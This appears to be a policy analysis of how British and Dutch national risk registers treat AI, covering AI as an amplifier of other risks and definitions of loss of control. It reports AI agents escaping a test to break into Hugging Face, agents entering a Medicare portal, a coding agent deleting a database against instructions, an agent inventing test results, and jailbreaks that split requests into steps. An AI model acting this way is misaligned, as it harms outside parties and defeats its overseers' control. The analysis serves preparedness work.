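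Participants then trace their scenario's effects after one year, two to three years, three to five years, and up to 20 years or more. They decide what to change, what to keep and what to close down, and choose their three most important measures.

For advanced AI, this long view is an advantage over the register's five-year limit. Workshop participants can consider a system that might arrive in 2035 and ask which laws or institutions the country would need before then. They also don't have to agree on how likely the system is, which would probably take too long.

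The guidance is more mixed on extreme outcomes. Officials encourage participants to think unconventionally, to begin with a session in which they reject nothing as too improbable, and to keep the most challenging scenario. But they also warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". They write that the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad, like the present. If a discussion heads towards either extreme, they advise the organiser to ask what the upside or downside would be.

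The advice to steer discussion away from dystopian extremes is sensible for a workshop on skills shortages. For AI, it might lead a group to neglect the scenarios that most need a government's attention, because a permanent loss of human control is about as dystopian as they get. Whether this happened in the government's own workshops isn't public. But officials drew on the same government toolkit for their analysis and for the guidance, and every future in the AI entry is moderately bad, which is roughly what one would expect if someone had kept steering the discussion away from extremes.

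### What AI misses without a score

AI has no scores, so it has no position on the grid. The government also uses likelihood and impact to draw up its list of the most significant risks, so AI can't appear there under its own name however dangerous it becomes. Its absence doesn't mean the government judged AI to matter less than flooding or snow, though many readers presumably don't know this.

Because the AI entry has no reasonable worst-case scenario, planners have nothing to measure their preparations against. Planners for river flooding know how long the flood and the power cuts might last. An acute entry also lists the capabilities that a response would need, from specialist police teams to medical care. Planners can't work out from "AI could significantly disrupt certain sectors" how many engineers they would need on call, or how long a hospital should be able to run without its software.

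Acute entries may also influence private spending. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, predicts that investment in cyber resilience will speed up because the government has recognised cyber attacks on water, data and police systems as national risks. This forecast may be optimistic, since the publication's readers include companies that would profit from the investment. Still, a supplier can design a product for an attack on a water company much more easily than for the general evolution of AI.

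Another weakness of listing AI as a chronic risk is that the government may update its entry less often. It can revise an acute risk whenever it has better evidence, as it did with the loss of drinking water. But it describes the Chronic Risks Analysis as a snapshot and plans to publish another before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until July 2029. A four-year gap does little harm to an entry on biodiversity, but much of an entry on AI could be out of date within a year, since officials themselves estimate that computing resources for training double every few months.

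The government can still bring AI back into the scored assessment. Whenever officials update the classified assessment or the public register, the 2026 guide requires the owner of each risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in that risk, interact with it and make it worse. The guide mentions AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains. An earlier UK government policy paper described working with departments on acute risks that climate change and AI could exacerbate, but the guide makes considering these effects an obligation.

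The department responsible for assessing a type of cyber attack would have to show how AI changes the attackers' capability and include this in its estimate of the likelihood. If AI raised the chance of the attack over two years from 4% to 6%, the score would go from 3 to 4. But if AI tripled the chance from 1.5% to 4.5%, the score would remain at 3, because that band runs from 1% to 5%. A large effect on likelihood can therefore leave the risk's position on the grid unchanged, and readers would learn of it only if the department described it in the text of the entry.

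The rule is sensible for present-day AI, which does much of its harm through fraud, cyber attacks and other risks already assigned to departments. It does much less to prepare for an AI system escaping, because it only requires each department to explain how AI affects the risks on its own list. No department has to plan for finding an escaped system or shutting it down under the rule.

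## Present-day AI as a cause that worsens other risks

The rule that departments must show how AI affects their own risks treats AI as a risk amplifier, something that makes other listed risks more likely or more harmful but is not itself listed as an event. The UK government describes this idea without using the term, writing that chronic risks "can also increase the likelihood and impact of acute risks". The Dutch intelligence services call AI a *versterkende factor*, or strengthening factor, for existing threats.

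Treating AI as a cause that worsens other risks fits most of the harm that people do with AI today. It fits less well when an AI system fails or acts without anyone intending harm. It also makes it easy to overlook problems that affect many sectors at once.

### Amplifiers, hazards, threat actors and vulnerabilities

An emergency usually needs a source and a vulnerability. The source may be a hazard, which nobody intends, such as a storm, or a threat actor (a person, group or state that wants to do harm). A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a known flaw in a control computer. An amplifier makes a hazard, threat actor or vulnerability worse. For example, climate change strengthens some storms, and a cheap hacking tool lets a weak attacker do what only a strong one could do before.

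AI can play all four roles, as the example of a water company shows.

| Role | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A main bursts and cuts off a city | An AI system misreads its sensors and stops the pumps |
| Threat actor | A hostile state's hackers break in | An AI agent breaks in while pursuing a goal of its own |
| Vulnerability | A control computer has a known flaw | Intruders can fool the company's AI system with altered data |
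| Amplifier | A drought has already emptied the reservoirs | An AI model helps an unskilled hacker write malware |

In *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, the Dutch services put AI mainly in the last row. They argue that the technology itself is not a threat to national security, and that the danger lies in how someone uses it and with what intent. One person may use ChatGPT to summarise a report while another uses it to write fraudulent emails. This is true of a tool that acts only on instructions, but the argument depends on there being a person with intentions, so it can't settle whether AI also belongs in the first two rows.

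AI can be a large danger even when it is classed as an "amplifier" of other risks. If AI doubled both the chance of an attack and the damage from it, the expected harm would be four times as high. If it did this to 20 entries in a risk register, it would probably matter more than most of the entries, even though it would have no entry of its own.

### Which score changes

AI mainly makes cyber attacks more likely, because it increases the attacker's capability, one of the three things British officials assess for malicious risks. The Dutch services describe how a language model can help at several stages of an attack. An attacker can use it to choose targets and collect information about them, and researchers have shown that ChatGPT can quickly gather details of a bank's computer systems. The model can then write convincing emails in a language the attacker doesn't speak, or imitate a particular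 person's style. It can also help write malware and may help find flaws in the victim's code. Developers build in safeguards, but attackers have got round them by splitting a forbidden request into separate steps. Criminals also offer their own models, such as WormGPT, on online forums and dark-web markets.

The number of capable attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose 20 groups could carry out an attack, and each had a 1% chance of succeeding within two years. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. If AI enabled 100 groups to carry out the same attack, with the same 1% chance each, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, even if the original 20 became no more skilled. On the British scale, the likelihood score would rise from 4 to 5.

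AI can also increase the impact of cyber attacks. Better-disguised malware can spread for longer before anyone finds it, and AI could help it pick out the most valuable data. Defenders also use AI, for example to spot unusual traffic on a network, so the net effect is uncertain. In 2024 the Dutch services wrote that AI's influence on these attacks was not yet clearly visible.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027, according to Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. The centre also expected a growing divide between organisations that can keep pace with such attacks and those that can't. A single national score would hide this divide, because the same advance in AI might put a small water company at much greater risk while leaving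 a large bank no worse off.

AI could raise the likelihood of a biological or chemical attack by giving more people the knowledge to make a weapon, and the impact by helping them design a more dangerous agent. In 2024 the Dutch services didn't rule this out, but they saw no substantial threat from AI to physical safety at the time. They cited a test by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that people couldn't make biological weapons with the language models then available. They also noted that other researchers had used generative AI to develop biologically active proteins that don't occur in nature. Developers have released much more capable models since the RAND test, so it offers little reassurance now. The UK government already counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the country's most significant risks, so even a modest increase in their likelihood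 or impact would matter.

Fraud already happens every day, so AI can only increase the number of victims and the amount they lose, not its likelihood. Criminals offer a model called FraudGPT, and anyone can now clone a voice from seconds or minutes of audio, which could help a fraudster pose as a relative or a manager. British officials classify fraud as a chronic risk, so they don't score it or AI's effect on it.

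Officials can observe disinformation much more easily than they can observe the harm it does. In July 2024, the Dutch services and police helped to disrupt a Russian influence campaign whose organisers had used AI to generate fake profiles on X. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a telephone message in which a voice, probably a fake of Joe Biden's, urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Neither example shows how many people changed their minds or stayed at home as a result.

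The services likewise think AI has probably increased the volume and reach of extremist propaganda, but they doubt that this leads more people to radicalise or turn to violence, since what persuades one person may not persuade another. A department that only counted AI-generated posts could therefore greatly overestimate how much AI worsens the threat.

Disinformation does its most sudden harm when it helps to start violence. A document on the UK Parliament website describes a worst-case scenario for public disorder in which unrest breaks out in several places at once, lasts for days and strains the police and courts. False videos could make such unrest more likely and increase its impact by spreading it to more towns.

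Dependence on a few AI suppliers mostly makes the victim more vulnerable. The Dutch services note that Europe largely relies on big technology companies for the newest AI software. A supplier could use this dependence as leverage, for example to resist stricter rules on personal data. A foreign government could demand data from a supplier under its control or, in the most extreme case, sabotage critical infrastructure through the AI applications in it.

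The two scores may move in opposite directions here. If ten hospitals share one supplier instead of each using a different one, a single supplier's failure affects all ten hospitals rather than one. But a large supplier can probably afford better security and more engineers than a small one, so failures might also become rarer. An owner who looked only at how often systems fail would conclude that the risk had fallen.

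### The British entries of 2026

The new register, which the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026, has three new cyber entries, on attacks against the police, water companies and data centres. The Cabinet Office said these came at a time when AI was spreading fast and becoming more sophisticated. Darren Jones, by then the minister responsible, said that AI gave criminals new ways to attack the country. Other additions, such as accidental damage to the gas transmission network, have no obvious connection with AI.

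Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the data scenario as a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, where several companies keep their own servers. The attackers steal customer records and other information. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, but restoring the information could take years.

In the water scenario, an intruder gets into the computers that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its systems. A large population faces a major disruption to water and sewage services, and recovery could take several months.

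The police scenario was in the classified assessment before the government published it. In the version on the UK Parliament website, malware or ransomware spreads through critical policing systems and quickly affects every force in the UK, or a critical number in one region. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the worst effects are likely to last several days and that disruption could continue for months. Officers would lose access to intelligence, and prosecutions might collapse.

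All three scenarios have the same scores, a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths. The government rates a failure of water infrastructure two bands higher, as catastrophic, perhaps because the water cyber scenario concerns a single company. AI could make the most difference in this scenario. If it let attackers hit several water companies in the same week, its likelihood and impact scores could both rise.

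A "digital resilience failure" can happen without an attacker. Communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices fail widely. Officials put the likelihood between 1% and more than 25% and the impact between moderate and catastrophic, which covers three of the five bands on each scale. The government is evidently willing to publish an entry with a very uncertain score if it can describe the event.

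Among the new entries, this one comes closest to a failure of present-day AI. If a faulty update disabled a model that banks, airports and hospitals all used, the consequences would resemble those of the July 2024 outage, and plans for one would help with the other. But an AI model can also keep running while giving wrong answers, which can be harder to notice than an outage. If a hospital's software recommended slightly wrong doses for a month before anyone noticed, staff would have to check that month's records as well as repair the software.

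The new entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information environment, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could make most of them easier, but the official accounts of the new entries never present AI itself as the source of the emergency. The UK government says it monitors how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the risks in the register. Its only worked example is a cyber attack in which AI helps the attacker.

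### The Dutch assessments

The Dutch national risk assessment, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), already described climate change as an amplifier that makes several threats both more likely and more severe. Extreme weather is one example, but the analysts also expect climate change to increase social and international tensions. The assessment lists four topics that cut across its nine threat themes, and AI is not among them. The four are climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society, and hybrid threats, in which a state combines hostile acts such as disinformation and cyber attacks while staying below the threshold of armed conflict.

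Some of the results are still relevant to AI. An attack on a cloud provider was among the nine scenarios with the highest combination of likelihood and impact. Two others concerned dependence, one on foreign production and one on imported fossil fuels. The analysts also warned that the knock-on effects of cyber threats can be hard to estimate. Besides the scored scenarios, they examined *sluimerende dreigingen* (slumbering threats), so the Dutch method can include dangers that have not yet become events.

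The analysts assess each scenario against six national security interests. In December 2024 the general and military intelligence services and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security organised their study of AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, around the same six interests.

| National security interest | AI's effect, according to the study |
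|---|---|
| Territorial security | Autonomous weapons, faster military decisions, more capable cyber attackers |
| Physical security | No substantial threat yet; new weapons and sabotage of self-driving cars are possible |
| Economic security | Dependence on technology companies and foreign suppliers |
| Ecological security | No known attackers; effect of energy and water use hard to quantify |
| Social and political stability | Disinformation, extremist propaganda, discriminatory decisions |
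| International legal order and stability | A race for technological leadership, mainly between the United States and China |

The services conclude that AI very probably strengthens existing threats, and they expect this to apply to nearly all the threats the country faces. The degree varies with the application and the threat. But they state that they are not determining how great a threat AI is, and they give no scores. Ministers can use the study to see where AI may worsen threats, but not to compare AI with a flood from the sea, one of the two most harmful scenarios in the 2022 assessment.

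The study also describes a possible shift in military power, which goes beyond worsening other risks. The services believe that Western military technology is still superior to that of China and Russia, and that this superiority helps protect the Netherlands. If AI allowed China to catch up, the military balance would change without any particular attack or accident. Such a change would be hard to record in a list of events, and no single department could plan for it as it plans for a flood.

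The services also considered whether AI could take control from people. They reported that some experts fear this could happen gradually as people leave more important decisions to AI, or because systems try to expand their own influence. They wrote that no existing system could survive on its own and copy and adapt itself, although advanced models could already do some of the tasks this would require. They considered the idea of AI taking control disputed, and rated the chance that it would ever affect national security as *zeer gering*, or very small.

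The services published neither a percentage nor a method for that judgement. They formed it nearly two years ago, when, by their account, most experts questioned whether human-level AI would ever exist. Elsewhere they go further and write that AI will certainly not mean the end of humanity. Their evidence doesn't support that certainty, because they do not entirely rule out the abilities needed for an escape.

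### What the owners of other risks can and can't cover

Treating AI as an amplifier of other risks has a large practical advantage because it makes the people who already know a danger responsible for dealing with it. For example, the officials responsible for water should know which pumps staff can run by hand and how many tankers are available. A central AI team would have to learn this.

The approach also avoids double counting. If the register had a general entry for "AI-enabled attacks" as well as entries for attacks on water, police and data, the same deaths would appear under more than one entry. Ministers might then fund two teams to prevent the same attack, or each team might assume that the other was responsible for preventing it.

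But no one is required to add up AI's effects across departments. If AI raised the likelihood of ten risks from 1.5% to 4.5% each, all ten British scores would stay the same. If the risks are independent and cover the same period, the chance that at least one happens would rise from 14% to 37%, even though each risk's owner could accurately report only a small change.

Treating risks as independent underestimates the chance that they occur together if they share a cause. If the software at a water company has a 3% chance of failing, and so does unrelated software at a hospital it supplies, the chance that both fail is about 0.09%. If both organisations rely on the same AI model and every failure comes from that model, the chance is 3%, more than 30 times higher. They would also need the same few specialists to repair it, so a plan made for one failure may depend on people who are busy elsewhere.

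In 2021 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that people can use for almost anything. The intelligence services cite the council's argument that AI is too all-encompassing for one or a few ministries to manage. This is a reason to involve every department, as the amplifier approach does, but also to have somebody examine AI as a whole.

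In Britain, the science ministry might add up AI's effects across departments, since its AI risk register, according to Jarvis, covers every kind of AI risk to national security, defence, the economy and society. It could do so if the owners of the other risks shared their estimates.

Officials could also give the sudden loss of an AI service that many sectors depend on its own entry, as the UK government does for a national power outage. A power cut does much of its harm through water, communications and transport, which have their own owners, but it is listed separately because the failures would happen at the same time and the response would need central coordination. "Digital resilience failure" may already cover much of the risk from losing an AI service, but officials would need to add how long each sector could manage without AI.

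Harm without a human attacker is harder to assign to a risk owner. The Dutch services recognise that careless use of AI could damage national security, with consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of critical processes. The owner of an accident risk could assess such harm much like any other technical failure, if it knew where organisations were using AI.

The owner of a malicious risk would have more difficulty with an AI agent that broke into a water company without anyone ordering it to, and agents have already carried out autonomous intrusions. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by asking which groups want to harm the company and what those groups can do. If nobody ordered the intrusion, there is no such group to assess, and the estimate might omit the risk. The usual remedies would be weaker too. Police can arrest a hacker, and a government can impose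 sanctions on a state that employs one, but neither step would stop an agent still running on somebody else's servers.

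## Loss of control as a risk in its own right

Researchers and officials use "loss of control" for the gravest cases of an AI system acting without anyone's orders. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said publicly that MI5 needed to think about autonomous systems that might one day evade human oversight. He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

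A warning like this is hard for a risk assessor to use, because officials have to agree which events count as loss of control before they can write a scenario or assign the risk an owner. Existing definitions can cover anything from an unwanted online purchase to human extinction.

### What the definitions include

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the nearest thing to an agreed international account of these risks. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, including Britain, commissioned it. The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

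Both parts of the definition exclude many cases. If criminals steal a model and run it on their own servers, the developer has lost control of it, but it is not outside anyone's control because the criminals control it. And if an engineer can stop a runaway agent by cancelling its password, regaining control takes almost no effort.

In the 2025 edition, the second part was instead "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left open whether a disaster would count if people could end it, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 wording includes such a disaster. This helps emergency planners, because difficult and expensive recoveries are the ones they can prepare for.

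According to the 2026 edition, loss of control requires three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have put it somewhere it can do harm, for example with access to cloud computers or permission to run code. Some experts think this combination will never occur, or that monitoring would catch it in time. Others consider extinction a plausible result.

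The definition covers only what specialists call active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. The House of Lords Library also describes a passive form, in which people stop overseeing a system properly. This can happen because the system's decisions are too fast or complex to check, because staff trust it too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can supervise. Under the UK's distinction between chronic and acute risks, passive loss of control seems chronic and active loss of control acute. Officials could use these existing categories to split the current AI entry in two.

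Other definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, counts humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as loss of control. Read literally, this definition would include an agent that cheats on a test. Stix and colleagues doubt that regulators meant to include such cases, because the code also requires a significant effect on the European market.

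### Degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what people have in mind when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of those ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics and two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of large-scale manipulation.

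The researchers plotted the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set off. They compare interrupting that harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They used the graph to define three degrees of loss of control.

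**Deviation** is harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion. In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. Stix and colleagues don't count deviation as loss of control, though they think some deviations may be early warnings of it.

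**Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category.

**Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. All four scenarios in this group end in extinction.

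Stix and colleagues derived the $1.4 billion threshold by adjusting a figure from a 2011 American risk assessment for inflation. In that assessment, officials treated a cyber attack on data as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses, but they set the threshold at only $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure. They would therefore have counted $500 million of damage to a power grid by an AI system as a national-level event, while on the Apollo scale it is only a deviation. The same damage could also score 3 out of 5 for economic impact on the British scale, the score for losses of hundreds of millions of pounds. A government that adopted the Apollo categories would therefore be unwise to leave every deviation out of its national register.

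The middle category has the opposite problem of being too broad. It runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, so the worst event in it could cost nearly 400,000 times as much as the mildest. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide it further, which a planner would need before writing a scenario.

Another weakness is that the graph uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, because there was no separate data on persistence. It therefore can't show an event that is persistent but not severe, such as a system that copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries and does nothing harmful for a year. The system would be hard to remove, but the losses would be small. A government might care about that case more than any other, since it would still have time to act.

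The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses its own scale. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm at scale with "limited containment options". Because some containment is still possible at level 5, the same disaster could count as only bounded loss of control on Apollo's scale. Officials who exchange warnings across borders would have to say which scale they are using.

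The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Stix and colleagues likewise call it a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to tell when people lost control. This does not fit well with the British idea of an acute risk as a discrete event, and in practice the emergency might start on the day somebody notices the problem.

### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Several other things can look like loss of control from outside. Three questions separate most of them.

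| Event | Does a person intend harm? | Does an AI system pursue an unwanted goal? | Can people stop it at a reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyber attack | Yes | No | Usually |
| Misuse of AI | Yes | No | Usually |
| Malfunction | No | No | Usually |
| Contained misalignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not necessarily | Usually | No |

A recent British case shows how hard these questions can be to answer. On 26 November 2026 a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI. But Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham didn't explain whether AI had helped human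 hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself.

The attack was misuse if people launched it and could have called it off, even if AI did nearly all the work. Misuse would fit a wider pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combine human hackers, AI models and software that lets the models operate ordinary hacking tools. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. AI amplified a known threat in these attacks, so the existing cyber entries in risk assessments can account for it.

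Misuse and malfunctions can also lead to loss of control. A criminal might release an agent and then find that he can't recall it. Somebody might even design a system to be uncontrollable, either to cause harm or to protect it from interference. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions" could cause loss of control even if researchers had completely solved misalignment.

The last column of the table therefore matters most, because loss of control depends on whether anyone can end the event. Information about human intent is still useful to officials investigating how the event began.

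### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

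The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and that it then moved to contain them.

These agents were misaligned, and for several days they acted outside OpenAI's control. But the incident does not meet the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI was apparently able to contain the agents without extreme effort or expense once it knew what they were doing. It is a deviation on the Apollo scale unless the losses exceeded $1.4 billion, which seems very unlikely. It would count as loss of control on a literal reading of the European code, because OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably.

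It isn't contained misalignment either, because the agents harmed another company. The definitions don't cover systems that break out, harm an outsider and are then fairly easy to stop. Governments may well see many such incidents before a true loss of control, if one ever happens, so a risk register should have a category for them.

At the time of the 2026 report, which predates the incident, most examples of AI systems undermining oversight came from laboratory experiments. The July agents did it on their way to attacking a real company. The incident did not show that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down, which remains the hardest part of any loss-of-control scenario.

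The obvious place for a British official to file this incident is among the cyber attacks, near the new data-centre scenario, although an intrusion into one foreign company probably wouldn't have the national impact that an entry requires. Officials could still build a worst-case scenario from it by asking what would have happened if the same 700 agents had targeted the company that supplies software to most British hospitals.

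They would then have to choose between the two-year period for malicious risks and the five-year period for accidents. No person intended the attack, yet it had a victim and involved stolen access. The choice could change the score. A 10% annual chance of a serious incident of this kind would become 19% over two years and 41% over five, which score 4 and 5 on the British scale.

The two-year period seems better, because the abilities of AI agents change quickly whether or not anyone means harm. A five-year estimate would require assessors to guess what agents will be able to do in 2031.

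The method for malicious risks would also need a substitute for human intent, which was absent here. The *International AI Safety Report* offers one, because its three conditions match the British criteria of intent, capability and vulnerability quite closely. Capability appears in both lists, a system's harmful tendencies can stand in for intent, and the access people give the system is a large part of the vulnerability. Researchers can test for harmful tendencies, at least roughly, so officials could assess a misaligned agent with their existing method if they accepted test results in place of intelligence about an enemy's plans.

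### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed without authorisation. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) lists the Australian government among the targets of "unauthorised" actions by OpenAI's agents that year.

How this case should be classified depends on what the agents did after they got in. If they only opened pages they had no permission to see, it was a security failure for one agency to fix, and no national register would list it. If they copied patients' records, it was a data breach. If they had altered the records or stopped payments, officials could have treated it as the failure of an essential service. None of these would be loss of control unless the agents were also very hard to remove.

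Australia has no national risk assessment in which to classify the case. Under the British system, the ministry that ran the portal would probably handle a similar intrusion as a cyber attack on a public service. It would know how to restore the portal and warn patients, but it would know much less about why the agents had entered it or whether they would soon try another.

To the staff on duty, such an intrusion might look the same as the later attack on the British benefits system. In both cases an unknown intruder uses automated tools against a government service, and it may take days to learn whether a person is behind it. Classifying incidents by intent is therefore of little use at the start of a response. It becomes important soon afterwards, because the quickest way to stop a stray agent may be to phone the company that runs it. By October the British government was studying how to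 respond to incidents involving agents.

Officials also need to hear about such incidents before they can classify them. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked the minister which reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face case and whether he thought them adequate. In risk assessments, officials estimate the likelihood of accidents partly from records of past ones. If companies don't have to report near misses, those records will consist largely of incidents that victims discovered.

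### The science ministry's AI risk register

Britain's science ministry already includes loss of control in its AI risk register. Jarvis cited that register in February 2026 when asked about the National Risk Register. Most of what the public knows about the ministry's register comes from earlier answers to members of parliament.

The minister Feryal Clark explained in September 2024 that the ministry had set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, in autumn 2023. The team developed the register and introduced it the same year. It owns the register, assesses and monitors the risks on it, and finds the parts of government responsible for dealing with them. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of their own AI risks and share it with the team.

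A risk can have an owner without anyone having to act on it by a particular date. In February 2024 an MP asked whether the science ministry had set a deadline for acting on risks once they were on the register. The minister Saqib Bhatti answered that the right plan depended on the risk, and that the ministry was often not the lead department.

The government has been vague about the register's contents. When another MP asked in 2024 how many risks it contained, the reply, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, gave no number but repeated a commitment to start publishing the register in spring 2024. After a general election that summer, parliamentarians were still asking in September and December whether there would be a register at all. Lord Vallance, answering for the new government, described the team that the ministry had set up in 2023. The government does not appear to have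 published any version of the register since.

According to Parallel Parliament, ministers said in early 2024 that the register lists individual AI risks and outlines the likelihood and impact of each. The public documents contain no such scores for AI. If the register still includes these assessments, and includes them for its loss-of-control scenarios, then officials have already estimated how likely loss of control is and how much harm it would do. Even very rough estimates would weaken any claim that the subject can't be scored.

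In March 2026 an MP asked how the science ministry defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute but gave no definition. When asked which mechanisms coordinated preparations across government, he repeated this reply word for word and named none. Asked about the adequacy of current risk modelling for frontier AI, he described the institute's role in making such assessments more rigorous but did not say whether they were adequate.

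The missing definition is the most serious of these omissions. The government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study preparedness for loss of control, and one of RAND's main recommendations in July 2025 was that governments and developers should agree on a clear, shared definition. Officials may have an unpublished definition. If they don't, one department could record the Hugging Face intrusion as loss of control while another recorded it as an ordinary hack, and a combined count of incidents would be meaningless.

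In July 2026 the government abolished the science ministry, which had kept the AI risk register, and divided its work among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Narayan became AI minister and now works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. It is unclear who now keeps the register. If it also moved to the Cabinet Office, the people who track AI risks would be in the same department as those who coordinate the national assessment, which could make it easier to move a scenario from one list to the other.

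### What a departmental register can and can't do

According to an older description of the method behind the classified national assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials filtered departments' long risk registers down to the most significant risks. Each risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and there had to be a credible possibility of it happening within two years. That generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, though other credible evidence could be enough.

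Somebody who thought loss of control very unlikely could still put the chance above the 1 in 100,000 threshold. Unless the current rules are much stricter, improbability alone is a weak reason for leaving it out of the assessment. Officials could more plausibly argue that it can't happen within the assessment period, or that they don't yet have a scenario planners could use. The classified assessment may also include loss of control, since the public version omits some sensitive subjects.

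A departmental register has advantages for tracking loss of control. Specialists can record a risk before they agree on a worst case, and keep it on the list even if it is ten years away. They can include slow problems and small incidents as well as disasters, and revise an entry when a new model appears. Such a register is useful for deciding which research to fund or which models to test, and it would be a suitable place to record the Hugging Face and Medicare cases together.

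An unpublished list of AI risks, kept by a specialist team in one department, is of little use to people outside that department. Hospital managers and local emergency planners can't prepare for scenarios they can't read. Ministers can't use the list to decide whether loss of control deserves more attention than a pandemic or a failure of the water supply, because it covers only AI risks. And if the team finds a danger to the power grid, it has to persuade the energy ministry to act, because that ministry has the staff, the powers and the contacts with electricity companies.

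An entry in the national assessment would bring loss of control to planners' attention. It would have a lead department, a written scenario and scores that outside experts had challenged, and planners could compare it with other emergencies that need their time. Officials would also have to settle questions they can leave open in the AI register: what counts as loss of control, how bad the worst plausible case is, and whether an attack by an AI system that nobody told to attack should be classed as malicious or accidental.

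## Scoring loss of control, and the case for giving it an entry

Britain has never published a score for loss of control, but in 2025 an Australian charity asked 64 experts to assess it using a method close to Britain's. The people who ran the study concluded in The Strategist that losing control of AI was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because the experts estimated the chance of a fairly small disaster, while British officials score the worst plausible case. Two larger surveys also found a lot of concern, but neither produced a number that officials could copy into a risk register. The case for an entry is still reasonable, because it depends less on an exact probability than on whether having one would change what planners do.

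### The Australian study

Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the study, gives the fullest account of the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to the Australian government. The experts specialised in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release in which the organisers also call for an Australian AI Act. Campaigners for new laws have a reason to welcome alarming results, and experts who volunteer for such a survey may well be more worried than their colleagues.

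The assessment covers five threats, two of which involve AI agents. In an unreliable action, the agent tries to do what its user wants but fails, for example by inventing the results of a security test it never ran. In an unauthorised action, the agent competently pursues a goal that nobody gave it, such as breaking into confidential databases when asked to do market research. The other three threats are the misuse of open-weight models, access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control.

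The study defines loss of control broadly, without requiring that control be hard to regain. Many events that fit this definition would therefore not meet the one in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

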